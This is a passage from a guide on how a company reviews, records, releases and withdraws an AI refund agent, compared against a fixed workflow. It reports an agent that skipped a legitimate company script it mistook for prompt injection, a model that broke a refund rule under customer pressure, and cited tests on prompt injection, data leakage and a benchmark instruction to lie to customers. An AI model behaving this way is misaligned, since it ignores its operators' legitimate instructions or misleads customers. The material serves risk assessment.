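Sending more attack messages won't solve this. Kaur argues that a hundred messages from one expert count as one trial if the expert adapts each message to the last reply. The shop could hire five experts who work separately and start from scratch. If all five fail, the 95% upper limit on a sixth expert's chance of success is still about 45% (1 − 0.05^(1/5)), assuming the sixth is no more skilled than the others. The team has to use this exact formula because the rule of three is inaccurate for so few trials.

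Kaur also recommends testing the experts against a model known to have the weakness. If they can't break that model, their failure to break the shop's agent is little evidence that it lacks the weakness. The experts' campaigns are still worth paying for because they find holes that the team can close. But they can't justify treating the chance of an attack as negligible, so the shop has to rely on the $100 limit to keep the loss from a successful attack affordable.

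### Harms to forbid instead of pricing

Expected loss suits small wrongful refunds because the shop pays for them itself and can afford them. It can lead to an unacceptable choice when somebody else bears the harm. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes a refund agent that can see a customer's "critical" risk level, a watchlist flag and staff notes, but policy forbids it to reveal any of them. Suppose B leaked such details five times a month and each leak cost the shop $50 in goodwill. That would add $250 to B's monthly costs, which would still be lower than the workflow's. Choosing by expected loss would therefore mean accepting the leaks, although the people harmed gain nothing from the shop's saving and never agreed to the risk.

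Expected loss is also hard to estimate for rare, severe harms. If nobody knows whether the chance of leaking the whole customer database is one in 1,000 or one in 100,000, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100. NIST says a team shouldn't dismiss a very harmful attack just because it seldom succeeds in tests.

The team should therefore forbid some actions before it calculates anything, and enforce the ban outside the prompt. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) tested a rule that refunds go only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. A customer demanded the money through PayPal, threatened to complain and refused to speak to a person. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the rule even though the prompt included it. When code checked the payment method before each refund, the agent refused and passed the case to a human.

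An agent can also disregard an instruction it considers wrong. In a test from *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a support agent authorized to refund up to $500 correctly did not issue an $899 refund itself. But it skipped the company's script for persuading customers to stay because it mistook the script for a prompt injection. A company therefore can't count on an agent to follow its instructions, even legitimate ones.

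A team should ban some instructions outright. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a shop that tells its agent never to admit that it has denied a refund, and to say instead that the request is with the finance department, even though nobody has sent it there. The team could estimate what the resulting complaints would cost, but it should forbid the lie whether or not customers find out.

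The same benchmark supplies other entries for the action list. In one task, two customers have similar accounts and the agent has to act on the right one. In another, a customer's comment claims that an employee already agreed to a full refund. With these added, the team can complete its list, assign the tiers and name the owner:

| Action | What could go wrong | Agent B | Workflow A |
|---|---|---|---|
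| Read the customer's message | It contains a false promise or a hidden instruction | Alone | Alone, but only to choose a category |
| Look up an order | The agent opens a similar customer's account | Alone, for the logged-in customer only | Code does it, with the same limit |
| Refund up to $100 | 300 customers use the same trick | Alone | Code pays if the records support the claim |
| Refund more than $100 | A clerk approves without checking | After approval | Never: a clerk handles the request |
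| Pay to a new card or account | A thief collects the money | Never | Never |
| Read staff notes or risk flags | The customer learns what they contain | Never: code sends flagged customers to a clerk | Never: same rule |
| Write to the customer about the decision | The message promises money or invents a referral | Alone, from approved messages | Code sends an approved message |
| **Accountable owner** | | Head of customer service, and the finance director accepts the possible $30,000 loss | Head of customer service |

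B's third row is debatable, since a shop can rarely get a refund back. Under a strict reading of Arora and colleagues' rule against irreversible actions, B couldn't pay even $20 on its own. The team instead follows IMDA's example of an agent that needs approval only for payments above a set amount, because the shop can afford to lose a $100 refund. The same argument doesn't work for C, which could lose the shop five times as much.

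A fair objection to a ban is that a customer whose card has expired must now wait for a clerk, and handling 100 such customers a month would cost the shop $500. The team should count that cost and can look for a cheaper way to prevent the same harm. It can do both without deciding how many leaked notes a month's saving would justify.

### The figure that decides the verdict

Before making any of these calculations, the team agreed that an agent would have to cost at least 15% less to run than the workflow. The team expected the agent to cost about $40,000 more to build and secure, and wanted to recover that money in about a year. A 15% saving is $3,255 a month, which would recover it in about 12 months. B saves $1,600 a month and would take 25 months, so the team builds the workflow.

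This verdict depends on the threshold as well as the costs. With a threshold of 7%, the shop would have chosen B. Nobody can prove that 15% is right, but the team chose it before anyone knew which design it would favour.

The verdict also depends on the estimates, so the team changes them one at a time to see which could reverse it:

| Estimate | Value used | B loses its lead over A | B reaches the 15% threshold |
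|---|---|---|---|
| Requests A resolves | 60% | Above about 63% | Below about 56% |
| Requests B resolves | 75% | Below about 72% | Above about 79% |
| B's wrongful refunds | 1% | Above about 1.5% | Below about 0.45% |
| Monthly chance of an attack | 2% | Above about 7.3% | Never |
| Cost of each request left to staff | $5 | Below about $3.93 | Above about $6.84 |

In the first row, each percentage point drop in A's resolution rate means staff handle another 100 requests at a cost of $500, while the shop avoids $20 in wrongful refunds, so A costs $480 more. B's $20,100 is 15% below $23,647, so B reaches the threshold if A costs $23,647, which is $1,947 more than expected. At $480 per point, that is a drop of about four points, from 60% to 56%.

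The estimated chance of an attack doesn't change the verdict. Even with no attacks, B saves only 10.1%, so the shop would build the workflow whether the chance is 1% or 5%.

The team should first measure the share of requests that A resolves, because a small error in that figure reverses the verdict and the team can check it without building an agent. It can take a random sample of past requests, apply the workflow's rules to them, and have clerks judge the results. A request should count as resolved only if the customer didn't have to contact the shop again. With 600 requests, the margin of error is about four points either way, which is too wide to separate 60% from 56%. Increasing the sample to 2,400 reduces the margin to about two points.

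The share of requests B resolves matters almost as much, but the team can't measure it until it has at least a prototype. To reach the threshold, B's share has to be about 19 percentage points higher than the workflow's, and the team has assumed a gap of 15. In the retail test by Kumar and colleagues, the agent's lead was only four points. With that gap, B would resolve 64% of requests and cost about $25,200 a month, compared with $21,700 for the workflow.

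The last row of the table points to a cost the team left out, which is wrongful refunds by clerks. The workflow leaves more requests to clerks than the agent does. Modern Retail cites an industry estimate that about 14% of retail returns are fraudulent, but it doesn't give the share that staff wrongly pay. If the shop's clerks wrongly paid 4.6% of their cases at $40 each, every request left to them would cost $6.84, and B would reach the threshold. So the team should have a second clerk recheck a sample of old decisions while it measures A's share.

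Wrongful refusals could eliminate B's remaining lead. The workflow passes doubtful claims to staff and never refuses any itself, but B can refuse claims. The lead would disappear if B turned away 75 honest customers a month and the shop lost more than about $21 in future profit on each.

The team should also consider a fourth design, in which the workflow handles the requests it can resolve and passes the other 4,000 to the agent before any reach a clerk. If running costs fall in proportion, this would cost between about $17,600 and $18,800 a month, depending on how often the agent makes mistakes on the harder requests. The threshold of $18,445 lies within that range, so the shop can't yet tell whether the combination would pass. The shop needs the workflow in either case, and once it is running, they will know exactly which requests are left for an agent to try.

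## Recording the decision, reopening it, and how reviews fail

The online shop chose the workflow over the agent, but a change of a few percentage points could reverse that decision. If its staff remember only that they rejected the agent, they may never reconsider it, or they may repeat the whole argument when a new manager proposes it. With a written record, they can check whether the original reasons still hold.

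### The four verdicts

| Verdict | When it fits | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Build | The agent is expected to meet the threshold, and the owner accepts the risk within limits already in the design | The team assumes that the approval covers later changes |
| Build with conditions | The agent would pass if the team made specific changes | Nobody checks the conditions before launch |
| Build the simpler design | A form or workflow does the job nearly as well | The team loses interest and builds nothing |
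| Do not build | The harm comes from the job itself, or nobody will accept the risk of any design | Reviewers use it for a flaw that the team could fix |

A condition has to be specific enough for someone to test. The security specialist can test "the payment tool rejects any refund above $100" by requesting a larger one, but can't test "improve payment security." Each condition also needs a named person to check it and a rule that the feature can't launch until they have.

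A review should rarely end in "do not build." One proposal that warrants it is an agent for the shop that works out which customers are unlikely to complain and refuses their refunds. A simpler design wouldn't help, because a fixed workflow that did the same would be just as bad.

Reviewers sometimes avoid all four verdicts by asking for more information. That is reasonable if they say what information they need and when they will decide. Otherwise they have in effect refused the feature without giving a reason.

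### What the record should hold

Arora and colleagues compare their Agency Justification Record to an architecture decision record, a note in which programmers explain why they chose a design. They want teams to keep it up to date after the decision. The shop's record could fit on one page:

| Entry | What the shop writes |
|---|---|
| Job | Pay valid refund claims quickly and don't pay invalid ones |
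| Designs compared | A workflow, an agent with a $100 limit and an agent with a $500 limit |
| Verdict | Build the workflow |
| Why not the agent | The better agent would save about 7%, and the team had required 15% |
| Weakest evidence | The workflow's 60% resolution rate and the agent's 75% are both estimates |
| Disagreement | The product manager thinks that clerks make more mistakes than the team assumed |
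| Accountable owner | Head of customer service |
| What would reopen the decision | The workflow resolves fewer than 56% of requests, or clerks wrongly pay more than 4.6% of theirs |
| Next check | Three months after the workflow launches |

The reasons for a rejection matter because small changes can still add up to the agent that was rejected. For example, one programmer might let the workflow's model choose which record to open, another might let it retry a failed payment, and after a year the shop has an agent that nobody approved. Arora and colleagues want teams to record rejections to prevent this gradual growth.

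The disagreement is worth recording so the next reviewers know what to check. If the product manager turns out to be right about the clerks, the verdict changes.

If the team approves an agent, the record should also include the model version, the prompts, the full list of permissions, the tier for each action and the test results. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) argues that evaluations measure how an agent behaves under test but don't establish whether there is enough evidence to deploy it within a defined scope. The team should therefore record which conditions each test covered. For example, results from English-speaking customers with orders under $100 don't support a launch to business customers in Brazil.

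### Changes that reopen the review

An approval applies to the agent the reviewers saw. These changes should reopen it:

| Change | Example for a refund agent | What to review again |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The vendor retires the current version | Every limit and every handover to a person |
| New tool or permission | The agent can now issue store credit | The action list, including combinations with existing tools |
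| New data source | It starts to read product reviews | Where outsiders' text can reach |
| New user group | Business customers place $5,000 orders | The worst-case loss, and whether the old tests still apply |
| Newly connected agent | A warehouse agent begins to act on its messages | What both agents can do together, and who owns each |
| Near miss | A clerk stops a payment to the wrong customer | How it happened, and what else could happen the same way |
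| Missed threshold | The agent saves 6% instead of 15% | The comparison with the simpler design |

IMDA adds changes in the business and in the law. It suggests a lighter process for minor changes, such as refining a prompt, and a full governance review for material ones, such as a new model or more autonomy. Changes that affect high-stakes decisions may call for an immediate new risk assessment.

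A prompt edit is a reason to reopen the review if it affects any action or limit on the list, even if the edit is small. Rewriting a greeting doesn't require a review. But if the prompt tells the agent when to pass a case to a clerk, a small edit can change who decides the case.

A new model needs more than an accuracy test. Arora and colleagues require teams to retest the boundaries between tiers and the conditions for handing over to a person. For the refund agent, testers would again try to get a $101 payment through without approval. These tests might not have caught the change in Anthropic's incident-response agent, which stayed within its permissions when it asked another agent for a code fix. Teams therefore also need to watch a new version closely in its first weeks.

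One model update can affect many features. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents, nearly all of which rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A company with several agents should keep a list of which model each one uses, so it knows which reviews to reopen after an update.

Small changes can also add up without any of them seeming to justify a review. Clinton warns that a risk register reviewed quarterly can't keep up with systems that change faster than that, and recommends automating it. A nightly script could compare the agent's permissions with the approved list and alert the owner to any difference.

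Near misses deserve particular attention because outside information is poor. Reid and colleagues report that public databases mostly capture harms that are already public, while companies rarely share the subtler failures they find internally. The shop's own near misses may be the best evidence it can get, but its clerks will report them only if doing so is quick and doesn't get anyone into trouble.

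### Releasing the feature in stages

IMDA recommends limiting who can use an early release of an agent, which tools it has and which systems it can reach. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, limited all three when it introduced two coding agents in October 2025. In the first phase, only its own employees could use them. The agents couldn't connect to outside tools, and they worked only on systems that weren't critical and held less data.

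Meanwhile, GovTech built central logging and tested a way to connect agents to approved tools. The second phase was beginning when IMDA published the case in 2026. It extends the agents to other government agencies and then to outside contractors.

GovTech also used the first phase to make its safeguards easier to use. It let users run some commands in an isolated environment without constant approvals, and it dropped a complicated setup that had discouraged developers. The case study gives no incident figures, so it shows how to organise a staged release but not how much harm such a release prevents.

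If the shop later tries an agent on the requests its workflow can't resolve, it could use these stages:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Requests in the stage | Most it could wrongly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recommend a refund, which a clerk pays | 300 | $0 without a clerk's mistake |
| 2 | Pay up to $20 alone | 100 | $2,000 |
| 3 | Pay up to $100 alone | 100 | $10,000 |
| 4 | Pay up to $100 alone | 300 | $30,000 |

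The last column is the number of requests multiplied by the limit on each refund. Stage 4 reaches the $30,000 loss that the finance director was prepared to accept for the earlier agent. Before the agent could go beyond stage 4, the director would have to accept a larger loss, or code would have to stop payments at $30,000 until someone had checked them.

After stage 2, each new stage changes either the payment limit or the number of requests, but not both. If mistakes increase, the team has a better chance of finding out why.

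Releasing the agent in small stages limits the damage but gives only weak evidence that it is safe. By the rule of three, 100 requests without a wrongful refund are still consistent with an error rate of about 3%. Early users may also be unusually easy to serve, and a shop can't train its customers the way GovTech could train its own staff. Before each stage, the team should decide which results would let the agent advance and which would send it back. Otherwise they will tend to advance it just to meet the launch date.

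### Withdrawing the feature

A team that can switch an agent off in seconds may still be unable to withdraw it, because people would have to take over its work. If the shop had built the agent with the $100 limit and later withdrawn it, clerks would have had to handle another 7,500 requests a month. At ten minutes each, that is 1,250 hours of work a month, or about eight full-time clerks.

If the shop had kept the workflow available as a fallback, the clerks would receive only 1,500 extra requests, which would take 250 hours. The simpler workflow is therefore useful even after the agent outperforms it. The team should run it for a day now and then to make sure it still works.

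IMDA warns that staff can forget how to do a process by hand once agents take it over. New employees may never learn, since agents often take the simple tasks people used to train on. The shop could have each clerk handle some ordinary refunds every week. This would reduce the saving from using the agent, so it belongs in the original comparison.

The withdrawal plan should follow a fixed order:

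1. Stop the agent from accepting new requests.
2. Revoke its login, and stop any other agents it has started.
3. Pass unfinished cases to the workflow or a clerk, with a note of what the agent has already done.
4. Keep the logs, and find the customers whose cases need correcting.
5. Record why the team withdrew the agent and what would have to change before it returned.

If the agent is causing harm, staff should revoke the login first. The correction in step 4 may take the longest. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that many deployed agents still lack safeguards to contain or reverse their mistakes. A team should check during the review whether its own agent has these safeguards.

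### Lighter reviews at MSD

Holding a full review for every proposal would waste people's time. MSD, the drug company that sorts its agents into five levels, has 75,000 employees and uses agents for work such as preparing clinical trial protocols and checking documents. According to its case study in IMDA's framework, the review depends on the level:

| Level of agency | Review at MSD |
|---|---|
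| Lower | A quick, lightweight process |
| Middle | The company's established AI impact assessment |
| Higher | Escalation to an enterprise architecture review, with testing where appropriate |
| Highest | Technical controls as well as monitoring |

For the highest levels, MSD is building software that enforces its policies while agents run. It intends to have this in place before allowing more autonomy, so a team can't get such an agent approved by promising to watch it carefully.

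Giving some proposals a shorter check can save a lot of time. Suppose a company receives 200 proposals a year, and a full review takes four people three hours each. Reviewing every proposal in full would take 2,400 person-hours. If 140 proposals qualified for a one-hour check by one person, the total would fall to 860 person-hours, and the reviewers could spend more time on the difficult cases.

The weak point is rating the level of agency, because a team that wants a quick approval has a reason to describe its agent as simpler than it is. Someone outside the team should recheck a random sample of the low ratings. The level of agency also shouldn't be the only thing that determines how serious the review is. A fixed workflow that can pay $50,000 on one misread message needs a serious review even though it has almost no autonomy. MSD's case study doesn't report whether the scheme has reduced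 incidents or how often teams choose the wrong level.

### What developers at IBM described

Lee and colleagues interviewed 35 IBM developers, each from a different product team, and the interviews show what a reviewer is likely to meet. Before the interview, each developer described their product in a questionnaire and rated how relevant various risks were to it. During the interview, they ranked five of those risks and explained what their team had done about one of them. The researchers then sorted the answers into themes and counted how many developers raised each one.

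**Limited ownership.** Fifteen developers described risks that came from another team's component or that they considered outside their job. One said "I'm the tech guy" and regarded regulatory concerns as the organisation's responsibility. In a review, everyone agrees that such a risk is serious, but nobody offers to fix it. The reviewers should ask who will work on it and by what date. Someone who controls the component has to answer, so the risk still has no owner if that person is absent.

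The engineering costs that 22 developers cited continue after launch, because attackers find new methods and the team has to respond. A proposal that puts safeguards off to a second version, or leaves them out of the budget, makes the agent look cheaper than it is, so the team should add the missing costs before it compares designs.

The nine developers who lacked established guidance relied on their own judgement or on experience with earlier kinds of AI. A list of risks made this way may resemble one for a chatbot, with mostly risks such as wrong answers and offensive language. A reviewer can ask which of the listed risks exist only because the system can act, and if there are none, the list is incomplete.

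**Some safety controls make the product less agentic.** Fifteen developers had limited their agent's adaptability, such as by fixing its actions or responses in advance. Eight had restricted its tools, seven had added human approval or a similar limit on autonomy, and five had given it easier goals. Lee and colleagues see a tension between companies adding agentic abilities to a product and developers then removing them to make it safe. A reviewer can treat this pattern as a warning. If the safeguards amount to a fixed workflow, the team should probably build that instead, and it can switch with little wasted work if the reviewer notices before building starts.

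Safeguards can themselves be unreliable. Seventeen developers worried that their controls were inconsistent, often because the controls also relied on models. One said of such a check that "you are introducing another point of failure". Reviewers should ask how often a safeguard fails and who measured it. Ten developers had trouble assessing risks, and one who worked on a legal agent said there was almost no way to tell whether an answer was correct. Arora and colleagues' rules exclude an agent if nobody can verify the outcome.

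The study is good evidence that these problems occur, but weak evidence of how common they are. A developer who didn't mention costs may still have faced them, so 22 out of 35 doesn't mean that 63% of agent projects have the problem. Lee and colleagues also recruited people who had already worked on risks, at a company with an AI ethics board. Developers elsewhere may be less aware of risks. The three researchers who sorted the answers worked for IBM at the time, although they discussed the themes with colleagues who did not.

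### Risks that nobody tests

A review can produce a long list of risks without changing the product. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) count at least 74 published classifications of AI risks and say that almost all stop at naming the risks. They work for an audit firm that benefits if companies believe lists aren't enough, but their main example supports the point.

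Galdon Clavell and colleagues grade a risk by its worst test result, and they use published results for an early version of GPT-4 to show why. Testers gave the model private email addresses and checked whether it would reveal them. When they simply asked, it revealed none. After they showed it one example of a model giving away such information, it did so 51% of the time, and after three examples, 84%. A team that ran only the first test would have marked the risk as solved. The average of the three results, 45%, would still understate how often the model revealed addresses after it had seen examples.

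For each serious risk, the reviewers should write down a test, who will run it, and what result would count as a failure. If nobody can think of a test, the risk needs a hard limit instead.

Reviewers can also measure the wrong thing. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) summarises an argument by Metcalf and colleagues that the impacts in an assessment only stand in for the harm people experience, and should match it as closely as possible. The shop might count wrongful refusals and find few. In that count, a refused $30 claim for a scarf is the same as a refused $30 claim from someone who needed the money for food. The clerk who handles complaints can tell the team about this difference if someone asks.

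Teams that buy agents also face a gap in public safety information. Staufer and colleagues looked for 240 pieces of safety information about the 30 agents in their index and found nothing public for 135. Only four of the agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. The researchers used public documents up to the end of 2025 and gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four replied in substance. Developers may have run tests they didn't publish, so the figures measure disclosure and not how much testing took place.

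The index uses three labels that would improve most review records. "None found" means the researchers found no public information, "none" means they confirmed that something was absent, and "not applicable" means the question didn't fit. A reviewer who writes "no known incidents" about a vendor's agent could mean any of these. If the reviewer means "none found", the team should ask the vendor before signing the contract.

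### The case against heavy review

A refusal can leave the company with more risk than an approval with limits if Clinton is right that refusals lead employees to use agents anyway, with "zero telemetry and generally no off switch". He gives no figures, but the argument is plausible because an employee can connect a personal assistant to a work account in minutes.

The argument is weaker for product features. An employee can't secretly launch a refund agent to thousands of customers, because the agent needs access to the shop's payment system and a place on its website. Reviewers should worry more about unapproved use when they refuse a tool that employees could set up on their own.

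Clinton's own remedy also allows for refusals. He says people avoid security teams mainly because the approved route is slow. At Anthropic, compliance staff who aren't engineers built their own agents on an internal platform where the company could see those agents. A team that refuses within a week and offers a simpler design gives employees much less reason to bypass it than one that doesn't respond for three months.

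Reid and colleagues object that traditional risk assessments require a full list of the activities a system will perform, which nobody can write for a general-purpose agent. They say many agents never get past the experimental phase because assessors won't approve behaviour they can't characterise. Companies usually respond by restricting the agent to narrow, procedural tasks that fit the old assessment.

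They don't say how many agents this affects. Even if they did, the number alone wouldn't show that assessors are too cautious, since some experiments should end because a workflow did the job better. The objection is right that reviewers can't predict everything an agent will do, but they can often avoid this problem by assessing its permissions. A refund agent might write millions of different messages, but code can still stop it from paying more than $100. This works poorly for an agent that controls a web browser, because its possible actions are almost as hard to list as its behaviour is to predict.

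Reid and colleagues suggest two alternatives. The agent could submit each plan for approval, or the company could judge the agent over time, as it would an apprentice. Plan approval suits a few large tasks better than thousands of small ones, since approvers get tired. The apprentice model resembles a staged release, but an agent can't be held responsible for a mistake as an apprentice can, so the accountable owner has to take that responsibility at every stage.

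Delay may be the strongest objection to a heavy review. The shop spends $50,000 a month handling refunds by hand, and the workflow would cost about $21,700 a month, so each month of discussion costs the shop about $28,300. The agent was expected to save only $19,200 a year more than the workflow, so a month spent deciding between them would cost more than the agent's extra savings for a year. The shop should launch the workflow as soon as it is ready and continue discussing the agent afterwards.

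### Whether reviews reduce harm

The evidence that reviews like this one prevent harm is thin. Arora and colleagues haven't yet tested their record on real projects. IMDA's case studies describe what companies did but don't compare those companies with similar ones that did something else. Clinton reports one agent that stayed within its limits. Lee and colleagues recorded what developers said about safeguards but didn't measure whether the safeguards worked.

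A good study of whether reviews prevent incidents would be difficult to run. Companies tend to review their riskiest projects most carefully, so reviewed agents could have more incidents even if the reviews helped. Serious incidents are also rare. Suppose that 10% of agents cause one in their first year, and that a review halves the rate. By the usual rule of thumb, researchers would need about 440 reviewed agents and 440 unreviewed ones to detect the difference reliably. Few companies have that many. Results from older fields of engineering, such as bridge building, would apply only in part, because an agent's behavior can change when a supplier updates its model.

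A company can learn something from its own reviews much sooner by counting how many permissions each review removed before anyone wrote code and how many later incidents involved an action missing from the list. If reviews never change a design, they are probably a formality.

It can also estimate how many hazards its reviewers miss. Two people list the hazards separately, and then compare their lists:

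estimated total = (number found by A × number found by B) ÷ number found by both

If A finds 12 hazards, B finds 10, and six appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20. Together they have found 16, so about four are missing. The formula assumes that the two reviewers work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. In practice, both will notice the obvious ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The shop should treat four as a minimum and bring in a third person with a different job, such as a clerk from the returns desk.
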